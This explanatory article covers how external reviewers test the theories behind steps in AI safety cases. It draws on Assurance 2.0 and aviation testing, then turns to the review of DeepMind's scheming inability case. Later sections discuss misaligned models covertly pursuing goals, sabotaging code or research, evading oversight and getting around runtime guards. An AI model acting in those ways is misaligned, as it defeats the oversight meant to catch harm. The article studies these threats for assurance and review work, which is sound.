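# Reviewing AI developers' safety cases: how external reviewers test the theories behind argument steps

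## What is a safety case, and why does each step need a theory?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and defence industries have used safety cases for decades, and developers of advanced AI models began to adopt them around 2024. The system's developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer inside or outside the organisation then examines it, and it goes to whoever makes the decision, for example a board of directors or a regulator.

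*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch of a case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope is a release to anyone with a free online account, and the case no longer applies once the model's capabilities have grown by more than a stated margin. The evidence includes evaluation results and a report from outside testers who attacked the model. In the argument, the developer has to explain why this evidence is enough to show that the objective has been met. Test results without that explanation are not a safety case, and neither is a checklist of good practice, because the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

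### From nuclear plants to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies traditionally showed that their systems were safe by following design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, since a company could follow the rules without comprehensively assessing its system's safety. Safety cases then spread to defence, aerospace and, later, autonomous vehicles. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and critics think they give a false sense of assurance.

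The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases for AI a research agenda in 2024, and some developers wrote them into their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as "an assessable argument" that it has reduced the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level, and made general release depend on approval by a corporate governance body. By September, Google DeepMind (2025) promised safety case reviews before external launches whenever a model reaches a relevant "critical capability level", a threshold of dangerous ability. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies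 on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Risk Report. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective July 8, 2026, has a chapter on these reports that includes rules for their external review. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the reports make the company more transparent, though they still rest largely on self-reporting. Policies like Anthropic's are now common. Even before its 2026 revisions, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve developers that had published one.

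A safety case needs more than a framework, as Buhl and colleagues insist. Even if a developer shows that a model stays below every threshold in its framework, someone must still argue that models below those thresholds are safe enough to deploy.

Safety engineers also object that AI developers have mostly used safety cases to justify a release at the end of development, whereas in their own industries a safety case grows with the system from early design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one part of this process. AI developers may not be able to follow this example. Training does not produce the kind of deliberate design that could give reasons to believe a model is safe, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) warn in *Assessing Confidence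 with Assurance 2.0* that finding such reasons afterwards may be infeasible. An AI safety case therefore depends unusually heavily on its inferences, such as those from a test score to an ability or from a missing ability to the absence of danger.

### Claims, arguments, evidence

Engineers draw the argument as a tree to make such inferences visible. In the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, which dates from the 1990s, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, test or analysis. An argument is a link that explains why some evidence supports a claim, or why several lower claims support the one above. The top claim is usually something like "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk", and every branch should end in evidence or a stated assumption.

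CAE leaves its users a lot of freedom. Often the lower claims only suggest the claim above them, which makes the step inductive, and nobody has written down what is missing. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, proposed a stricter successor in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It asks that argument steps be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In a deductive step, the claim above must be true if the claims below are. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer deductive steps because every inductive step leaves a doubt unstated, and a reviewer can't investigate that doubt until someone states it.

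Assurance 2.0 also cuts the permitted kinds of step down to five.

| Step | What it does | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a precise meaning | "The software is correct" becomes "the software meets its written requirements" |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one property or description of the system with a claim about another | "The tests exercised all of the code" supports "the code contains no unintended functions" |
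| Decomposition | Splits a claim over parts, hazards or periods of time | "The model poses no cyber risk" becomes one claim about known kinds of attack and one about new kinds |
| Calculation | Derives a number in a claim from numbers in the claims below | The failure rate of a pump station follows from the failure rates of its two pumps |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim directly to an observation | A test log supports "the software passed all 500 tests" |

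Evidence normally needs two of these steps. Evidence incorporation gives a claim about what somebody measured, and substitution then turns it into a claim about something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger in the second step with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. In damaged aircraft back from combat, it had counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The count covered only planes that had survived, and those with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engine. The measurements were sound, but inferring from them that the fuselage needed the armour relied on an unexamined idea of how damage relates to survival.

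### Why a step needs a side-claim

A step can fail even when all the claims under it are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example from a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline. Three sub-claims support it, one for each activity in the response: monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day, the developer revises the safety case within a set time, and the developer shuts the system down within a day of the top safety claim becoming false.

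Even if the three periods add up to exactly seven days, the claim does not follow. Suppose that the monitoring team detects an attack on a Friday and the people who revise the safety case start on Monday. Every activity then keeps to its own limit and the system is still running on day eight. The step holds only with an extra premise, that the three activities follow one another without delay. Such a premise is a side-claim, or warrant: it states the conditions under which the step is valid. If W is the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ are the sub-claims and C is the claim above them, the step has the form

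(W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C

where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". Logically W is one more sub-claim. It gets its own place in the diagram because it does a different job, and because a reviewer who wants to attack the step will often do best to start there. (Do the people who revise the safety case work weekends?) In a decomposition over hazards, the usual side-claim is that the developer has found all the hazards and has considered them in combination as well as singly, which is a good deal harder to establish than a timetable.

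### Why a side-claim needs a theory

A side-claim still needs justification once it is written down. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a step which concludes that a test process is sound because the method for judging test results, the procedure, and the identity of the software under test are all sound. The side-claim is that nothing else could make the process unsound. Whoever writes this has in effect made up a small theory of sound testing while writing a safety case, and has probably not scrutinized it as carefully as a theory of testing deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby advise developing such theories openly and separately, so that experts can validate them and developers can reuse them in other safety cases.

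An assurance theory, in this sense, is a self-contained account of why a method or a kind of evidence justifies a kind of claim, and under what conditions. (Its inner structure is the business of the next section.) Bloomfield and Rushby explain the idea with an example that they take from the safety researcher Michael Holloway. A teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants an assurance case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's version rests on four points:

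- Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving.
- He has not been in an accident.
- He has a reputation for driving safely.
- Nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual.

These four points sound sensible, but the father also needs to explain why he chose them and whether they are enough. A proper answer would draw on accident statistics and research on risk among young male drivers. Holloway puts some of this material into the argument itself. Bloomfield and Rushby object that including all of it would swamp the argument, and that the father, who must also think about Tim's car and the route, can't be an expert in everything. They would have specialists write a separate theory of safe driving by young men, listing the observable properties that would justify calling a young man a safe driver. The father's argument then becomes a substitution step,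 in which he concludes that Tim is a safe driver because Tim has the properties listed in the theory. The four points might stay the same, but the father would now justify them by citing the theory and adding side-claims that it is credible (who wrote it, who reviewed it, where it has worked before) and that it applies to Tim.

The division of labour is attractive in a field with many similar products because, once experts have examined a theory, later safety cases can cite it without repeating the work. A reviewer then only has to check whether the theory suits the case and whether the developer has applied it properly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, say that standards bodies should deliver theories instead of guidelines. For AI, this is still mostly an aspiration. An AI developer who infers from a model's low score on a hacking test that the model is no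 use to criminals relies on a theory about what the test measures and what criminals need, but may never have written that theory down.

### Defeaters, and when to stop doubting

A recorded doubt about some part of a safety case is called a defeater. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which are easiest to see in the seven-day example:

- A rebutting defeater offers evidence that a claim is false. Attackers have sometimes exploited security flaws for long periods before anyone noticed, which tells against the claim that monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day.
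- An undermining defeater challenges the quality of the evidence. If the developer supports its shutdown claim with a successful drill, a reviewer might discover that the record of the drill is incomplete.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence alone and attacks the inference from it. The drill may have gone perfectly and still show little, because managers might not follow the same protocol under real pressure, with real revenue at stake.

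The third kind matters most for theories, since a theory is precisely what should license the inference.

In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the part of the case it targets unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes three ways to resolve a defeater. Someone can refute it, the developer can change the case (and perhaps the system) to address it, or the developer can accept the remaining flaw as a risk if it is small enough.

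Reviewers could keep raising doubts forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby take theirs from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A case is indefeasible when its authors and reviewers have dealt with all the doubts they identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This does not require certainty, and known risks may remain if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them. The standard is still demanding, and deciding which doubts are credible takes a good deal of human judgement.

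Small doubts about individual steps also add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components and calculated that 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95). The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, and Bloomfield and Rushby put little trust in the absolute numbers that such methods produce. Still, it gives an idea of how small the doubt about each step must be.

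### Why outsiders review

Developers should look for defeaters in their own safety cases, but they are badly placed to find them all. Barrett and colleagues cite research on motivated reasoning, which finds that people who want to reach a particular conclusion tend to judge evidence differently from people who only want to get it right. Developers writing a safety case start out wanting to conclude that their system is safe. Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and reading evidence to fit what one already believes, might lead even an honest team to test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it.

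A second reason for external review is that the company judging whether its model is safe enough also wants to release it. Barrett and colleagues (2026) give both reasons in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which discusses a review of DeepMind's argument that one of its models lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. It also matters who picks the reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

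The 2025 paper compares the arrangement to a trial, in which the defence lawyer and the prosecutor are both partisan and their biases roughly cancel out. The comparison is slightly too favourable, because it works best when both sides can see the same evidence, and a reviewer with only a published safety case sees only what the developer chose to publish. Another weakness is that external reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end, when changes are expensive.

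Reviewers also cannot check everything. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to understand the underlying reasons why the system should be safe and to examine a few parts of the case closely, rather than rebuild it or check every detail. Theories are an obvious part to examine, because a faulty theory weakens every step that depends on it. Barrett and colleagues (2026) accordingly recommend that reviewers check whether each theory is appropriate and whether the developer has applied it correctly.

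## When is a theory appropriate and correctly applied?

A reviewer who wants to make these two checks first needs to know what a theory should contain. The fullest description comes from Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, a paper about software that helps engineers to build Assurance 2.0 cases. They treat a theory as a small safety case in its own right, with five parts:

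- a general claim, with a blank where the name of the system goes
- preconditions, which must hold before anyone may use the theory
- evidentiary obligations, meaning the kinds of evidence that each user of the theory has to supply
- known defeaters, which are the doubts that experts already associate with this kind of reasoning
- a justification, which explains why the claim follows when the rest is in place

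Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from Honeywell, the aerospace company, which developed a notation called CLEAR for writing software requirements. A theory about CLEAR might have the general claim "requirements for x are correct". An engineer applying the theory to a drone's safety monitor replaces x with the monitor throughout. One precondition is that the requirements for x are written in CLEAR. Stating this precondition is useful even though it sounds obvious, because an engineer who can't meet it learns that this is the wrong theory before spending months on evidence.

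Varadarajan and colleagues compare the arrangement to functions in computer programming. A programmer writes and tests a function once, then calls it wherever the program needs it without rereading its code, though each call has to supply inputs of the right kind. Many tools for writing safety cases already offer reusable templates, but Bloomfield and Rushby think that these work more like macros, which paste ready-made text into a program. The pasted argument then needs justifying along with everything around it, whereas a theory comes with its own justification.

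Bloomfield and Rushby call a widely used theory "pre-certified" once experts generally accept the assessment of it. Reviewers then no longer have to examine the steps inside the theory. They still have to check where it came from, whether it suits the context, and whether the evidence the developer uses with it is relevant and strong enough. They focus mainly on the choice of theories and the reasoning that connects them. The danger is that an error in a pre-certified theory passes into every case that cites it, and reviewers may miss the error because they have agreed not to examine the theory's steps.

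### The two checks

A theory is appropriate if it is credible and about the right thing. Its credibility depends on who wrote it, how it was reviewed and how well it has worked before, as with the theory about young drivers. Varadarajan and colleagues have engineers establish what a theory is about by describing every claim by its object, property and environment. In the claim that some software is correct with respect to its requirements, the object is the software, the property is that correctness, and the environment is the setting in which the software runs. The theory and the safety case must match on all three.

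A theory might explain how 5,000 test conversations can show that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice about chemistry. A developer who cites it for an AI agent that browses the web and orders laboratory supplies has changed both the object and the environment. Citing it for the claim that the chatbot *lacks* dangerous knowledge of chemistry changes the property. A changed property is easy to miss because the same word can cover two properties. For example, Barrett and colleagues say that "uplift", the extra help that an attacker gets from an AI system, might have a stricter meaning near the top of a safety case than in the claims below.

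A developer has applied a theory correctly if its preconditions hold, the evidence exists, and somebody has either refuted each known defeater or justified accepting the remaining risk. Varadarajan and colleagues would like a theory to list every defeater, but nobody can guarantee that it does. A reviewer who only works through the list therefore checks only the doubts its writers thought of.

It makes sense to check first whether the theory is appropriate, because no amount of evidence will repair a step whose theory is about something else. More evidence may repair a step in which the developer has applied an appropriate theory badly.

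### Test coverage in aircraft software

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised a program's logic. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, requires it for the most critical aircraft software.

Decisions in a program often combine several conditions. Suppose that an aircraft's software may open the thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or the automatic braking system has sent a request. For MC/DC, the tests must show that each of these three conditions can change the outcome by itself while the other two stay fixed. There are eight possible combinations, and four of them are enough:

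| Test | Wheels on ground | Lever pulled | Automatic request | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the lever, and tests 3 and 4 only in the automatic request.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a theory of MC/DC could justify an aircraft manufacturer's step from full test coverage to the claim that the code contains no unintended functions. The reasoning depends on engineers deriving the tests from the written requirements, without looking at the code. If these tests leave some condition in the code unexercised, that piece of code may serve no requirement, and someone has to explain why it is there. If the tests exercise everything, each piece of logic in the code contributes to something the requirements call for.

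The theory is highly credible in aviation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. That verification includes code reviews and automated code analysis as well as this kind of testing, so this record can't be credited to testing alone.

Most of the reviewer's work is in the second check. Most importantly, the tests must come from the requirements. If a tester writes a test just to reach an unexercised branch, coverage can rise to 100 per cent without supporting the inference. The evidence must also concern the program that will run on the aircraft, so the reviewer needs to know which versions of the software and requirements the testers used, what platform they ran the tests on, and how they decided whether each result was right.

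A further doubt is that a line of code can run during a test and do something extra that no test looks for, such as altering a value on which another part of the program relies. Full coverage does not rule this out, and the developer needs other evidence against it. (In Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, the same evidence supports only the more modest claim that there is no unreachable code.)

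Even when applied perfectly, a theory establishes only the property stated in its general claim. Software can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause fatal accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to flawed requirements. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

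A developer of AI models cannot apply this theory unchanged, because a model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of learned numbers, not on the program that runs the neural network. Nobody wrote those numbers to meet a list of requirements, and they contain no explicit conditions for tests to cover. The program contains comparatively few decisions, and ordinary tests could cover most of them quickly.

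### What failure-free testing can show

A more general theory, which does carry over to AI, concerns what one may conclude when a system passes many tests without a failure. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the failure rate must therefore be no worse than about one in a billion per hour, because all the aeroplanes of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

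Could a manufacturer demonstrate this by testing? Suppose that a system has run for n hours without failing and that the engineers know nothing else about it. Let λ be its unknown failure rate, and treat all values of λ as equally likely beforehand. The probability that the system will run for another m hours without failing is then

n / (n + m)

When m equals n, the formula gives a probability of one half, so n hours without failure give about even odds of another n hours without failure. A manufacturer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to test for a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. For a probability of 95 per cent, n must be nineteen times m, or about two million years of testing.

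Airliners are nevertheless very safe, and regulators do certify them. This is possible because the engineers know a great deal about the system before the tests begin. Suppose that they are 95 per cent confident that it contains no critical faults at all. If it does contain some, its failure rate is an unknown λ. After n hours without failure, the probability of another m is

(0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ(n+m))) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−λn))

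The engineers do not know λ, so they assume the value that makes this probability lowest, which is why the method is called Conservative Bayesian Inference. For m = 10n, the worst value of λ gives about 0.96, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that n clean hours make another 10n clean hours likely. Without the prior confidence, the first formula gives about 0.09.

Bloomfield and Rushby then reduce the testing further by bootstrapping. On the first day of service, the manufacturer needs confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months. If these fly without critical failures, their flying hours count as evidence for the next period, and the same applies to each later period. They think 10,000 hours of testing might then be adequate, which is about fourteen months on a single test rig.

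Little of the 0.96 comes from the tests. Anyone who is 95 per cent confident before testing that a system has no critical faults is also at least 95 per cent confident that it will survive any number of hours. The tests mostly rule out faults that show up often. The most important precondition is therefore that the prior confidence is justified, and the formula will produce a result even if somebody has made that figure up. For aircraft, the justification is what Bloomfield and Rushby call near-complete understanding, meaning that the engineers know how the system works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or contains them.

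Suppose an AI developer gives a model 300 attempts to break into well-defended computer networks, and every attempt fails. If the model's true success rate is p, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at most about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound. The mathematics is uncontroversial, so if the claim is about a success rate, a reviewer can quickly confirm that the theory is appropriate. Checking that it is correctly applied is much harder, because the bound holds only under conditions that an AI developer may struggle to meet.

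The runs must be independent. If the developer made 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and success depends entirely on the task, the 300 runs count as only ten observations, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. The runs must also resemble deployment. An attacker may give the model better tools than the testers did, let it work for longer, or step in when it gets stuck. And the model must not recognise the runs as tests, since it might then behave differently.

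Even if all these conditions hold, a bound of 1 per cent can still be far too high. It would allow up to 10,000 successes in a million attempts, and the developer would need about three million clean runs to lower it to one in a million. An aircraft manufacturer makes up for this kind of shortfall in testing with prior confidence in the design. The AI developer would need a comparable reason, based on how the model works, to believe that the ability is absent.

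### From past cyberattacks to future ones

The invented safety case that the seven-day example comes from has another step that depends on a theory. Barrett and colleagues start from the claim that no new type of cyberattack has ever caused losses of more than $1 billion within seven days of its detection. They replace this with the claim that no new type of attack made possible by the AI system will cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. Since the developer also claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days, this would seem to cap the damage.

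A side-claim refers to a theory to justify the substitution. Barrett and colleagues do not present this as a strong argument, but it is useful for practising the checks because nearly all of them reveal an issue.

The theory would have to explain why past losses limit future ones. For example, it might hold that the damage in the first week depends mainly on how many computers share a flaw and how quickly their owners can repair it, and that AI changes neither. Establishing this would take substantial research in the economics of cyberattacks, and the conclusion might well be wrong. A purely statistical theory would treat past attacks as a sample and assume that future ones will resemble them. If the record contains 100 new types of attack, none of which crossed the $1 billion line, then by the same calculation as for the 300 runs, the chance that the next one will cross it could still be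 about 3 per cent, which is too high to support the claim that it "will not". The assumption that future attacks will resemble past ones is also doubtful here, since AI might let attackers work faster or hit more targets at once.

The details do not match well either:

- The record covers attacks that people devised without this AI system, whereas the conclusion is about attacks that the system makes possible.
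- Barrett and colleagues point out that their example counts only money. An attack that shuts down hospitals could kill people and cost much less than $1 billion.
- The historical claim starts the clock when somebody detects the attack, while the developer's seven days include the time needed for detection. Losses before detection therefore count in one claim and not in the other.
- Once attackers have used the system to write a malicious program, they can go on using the program after the developer has taken the system offline.

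Even if the developer could repair all this, it would still need a complete record of past attacks, with dates and losses, to apply the theory correctly. A known defeater is that victims may keep serious attacks secret. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely such doubts are to be justified by using one small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate a panel of 50 experts. The average answer was 69 per cent for the doubt about undisclosed attacks, and 71 per cent for the doubt that cyber risks may develop faster than developers can monitor them. These percentages deserve little weight because the simulated experts were all the same model, so their opinions were not independent. But a developer who relied on the theory would still have to answer both doubts.

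### Does frontier AI have any accepted theories?

Reviewers of real AI safety cases have had little opportunity to make these checks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends them but skipped them because DeepMind had not cited any external theories. It did examine a theory that was implicit in the argument.

This was a reasonable decision, since they had no separate document to compare DeepMind's argument against. Still, the absence of any cited theory is an important finding about a safety case. When a developer misapplies an established theory, a reviewer can point to the unmet condition, but without an established theory, the reviewer must first work out what the conditions should be.

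DeepMind may not have had much to cite. At the end of 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby thought that methods for evaluating AI lacked theories that would let anyone assure a model's behaviour with quantifiable confidence. Evaluators relied on random testing, robustness checks, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence. The methods lack a theory that would let evaluators extrapolate from the situations they have covered, or from a simplified model of the system, to the system in use.

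Standards could fill part of the gap, but Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no counterpart to DO-178C or to ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in cars. Such standards specify how much rigour each level of risk requires, whereas AI developers have to decide this for themselves. In 2026, the reviewers of DeepMind's case were similarly sceptical of testing, arguing from experience in other industries that tests of a black-box model's behaviour cannot by themselves give enough assurance for a high-criticality deployment. Bloomfield was one of those reviewers, so their view hardly counts as independent confirmation.

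Nothing in this literature has the standing for frontier AI that MC/DC has for aircraft software, but there are some partial candidates. The statistics of failure-free testing are an accepted theory, although an AI developer will find it hard to meet the conditions. Barrett and colleagues built their example on a published template for safety cases about cyber misuse, which other developers could reuse. But that template has unresolved defeaters, and a developer who copies its structure must still justify the steps. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the template is closer to a macro than to a pre-certified theory.

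### Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy

Bloomfield and Rushby want reasons that come from a system's design, and they do not expect better tests of AI models to solve the problem. Their example is the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An argument that the core, by design, doesn't contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion is much more convincing than a calculation that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into an explosive arrangement. The design argument covers every possible accident, including those that nobody has imagined or tested.

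Trained models offer few reasons of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that a large language model produces useful and harmful outputs in the same way, and that developers then use further training to suppress the harmful ones. They expect this suppression to remain imperfect because there are so many defects and each is rare. They call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem". That is a strong conclusion to draw from the fact that nobody understands these models in detail today. Research into the models' internal workings might one day supply the missing reasons, but developers can't cite them until then.

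Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, develop an approach that makes the safety of the whole system depend on the AI as little as possible. It treats the AI components as untrusted black boxes and relies on other parts of the system to constrain them. The main tool is a guard, a separate component that checks the AI's behaviour while the system is running. A guard makes sense where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

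A protection system for an AI does not need to track what goes on inside the AI. The protection systems of a nuclear plant, for example, monitor only a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and keep the plant within a region that engineers know to be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend diversity, which means comparing the AI's results with those of a second component that a different team has developed independently, and defence in depth, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

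A reviewer's job can be easier when a safety case relies on well-established theories. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and a short conventional program closes a valve whenever the pressure passes a limit. If excess pressure is the only hazard, the safety case doesn't need a theory of how the AI behaves. It needs a theory of how pressure causes accidents in such plants, and another of how to verify a short conventional program. Engineers have had both for a long time, and the reviewer can check whether they are appropriate and correctly applied.

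The remedy works less well for general-purpose AI, as Bloomfield and Rushby partly acknowledge. A second component may well fail in the same situations as the first, and reviewers cannot simply assume that the failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect diversity to improve safety considerably but to add much less to confidence in it. Where the task itself depends on AI, the guard will often need AI too, and the reviewer then has to answer the original question about the guard. For agents that write software, do research or deal with customers, it is hard even to specify correct behaviour.

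Relying on guards is harder still if the model might act against its overseers, the danger that DeepMind's safety case addresses. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby considered the threat of an AI takeover remote and expected any response to come from outside the system, for example through "coordinated destructive resistance". But a developer who wants to deploy a model has to argue in advance that it will not get around its guards. This requires a theory of either what the model can do or what it will try to do, and the guards were supposed to make both theories unnecessary.

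## How can a reviewer find theories the developer has not stated?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It contains a safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. DeepMind leaves open whether its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is misaligned, meaning that it has such goals. The company instead makes an inability argument, which is that even a misaligned Gemini 2.5 Pro would lack the capabilities needed to cause severe harm.

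The argument depends on two capabilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the setting it runs in, and its ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from the results that the model lacks at least one of the two. DeepMind mainly worries that a model working inside the company might sabotage code, research or decisions.

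### The 2026 review

Six people reviewed this case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each working about one day a week for three months. They came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

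Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted any doubts. Two of them later checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch of the argument, and then criticised each other's work. The reviewers' list has twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised.

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make decisions or had meant it as research. The published documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but in its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind called its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and did not tie them to any decision about acceptable risk. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. It now deems a model acceptable to deploy if the model is below every level in the framework, reasoning that such a model should lack the capabilities needed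 to contribute substantially to serious harm. The inference in the safety case has become part of company policy, though the outside commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition of the new level "notably vague".

### The argument in plain logic

DeepMind's diagram has two branches. One contains the claim that a misaligned AI needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The other contains the claim that the model lacks one or the other. Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm in its deployment, S that it has top human-level stealth, and A that it has at least basic situational awareness. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the argument is:

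1. H → (S ∧ A)
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A
3. Therefore ¬H

This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If the model could cause severe harm, it would have both capabilities, by line 1. But it lacks at least one of them, by line 2, so it could not cause severe harm.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore dispute line 1 or line 2, and DeepMind's tests bear only on line 2. Even if Gemini failed every existing test of stealth and awareness, line 1 would be no better supported, because it is a claim about how harm comes about in an organisation. DeepMind can rerun the tests on each new model, but line 1, which the reviewers named Theory 1, stays the same from one safety case to the next.

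Theory 1 is implicit in the sense that DeepMind stated it as a claim in its diagram but did not present or defend it as a theory. The reviewers therefore had to work out which deployments it covers and what it depends on.

### From staff to AI

Each half of Theory 1 needs its own support. DeepMind supports the need for awareness with what it calls expert consensus, citing two papers. It supports the need for stealth with a comparison to its own staff. The reviewers quote the supporting premise in the diagram as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", where default oversight means the ordinary checks that an organisation applies to its staff's work. DeepMind reasons that if these checks stop humans, similar checks will stop an AI unless it is as stealthy as the best humans.

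The reviewers find three premises inside this comparison:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
- Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee staff.
- AI systems resemble humans in the respects that matter for oversight.

They argue that DeepMind has not established any of them. They dispute the record of ordinary oversight, citing corporate disasters it failed to prevent. DeepMind had listed its own doubts about whether oversight of AI will be as close as ordinary oversight, and whether AI is similar enough for the comparison to hold. People may be unable to review large volumes of AI-written code properly, and economic pressure may lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly. An AI may also act faster than people can follow, or program better than its reviewers can.

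The premise about human staff also has two versions. The diagram's version has no exceptions, but in the text of its paper DeepMind says only that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company. If no human can cause severe harm under default oversight, then an AI with the stealth of the best human can't either, and the threshold in Theory 1 should be above the human level. If the most skilled humans can, the diagram's premise is false. "Top human-level" makes sense as a threshold only with the weaker version in the text, and then a lot depends on how rare the exceptions are. Google has about 185,000 employees, so if one person in a thousand has the necessary stealth, about 185 employees have it.

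Another reason history is weak evidence here is that most employees never try to sabotage their employer. A company that has had no severe insider harm may have excellent checks or just decent staff. The safety case, however, is about a model that is pursuing its own goals. The relevant record would cover only people who tried to do harm, and it is hard to compile because the most successful of them may have gone unnoticed.

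### A procedure for surfacing theories

The reviewers did not publish a method for finding implicit theories, but the checks they describe add up to one. The following procedure is a reconstruction from what they did:

1. Restate each argument step so that its conclusion follows from its premises.
2. Write down any premise that this requires and that the developer has left out.
3. Look for evidence attached to a claim with no explanation of why it supports the claim.
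4. Compare the diagram with the text.
5. Define the vague terms.

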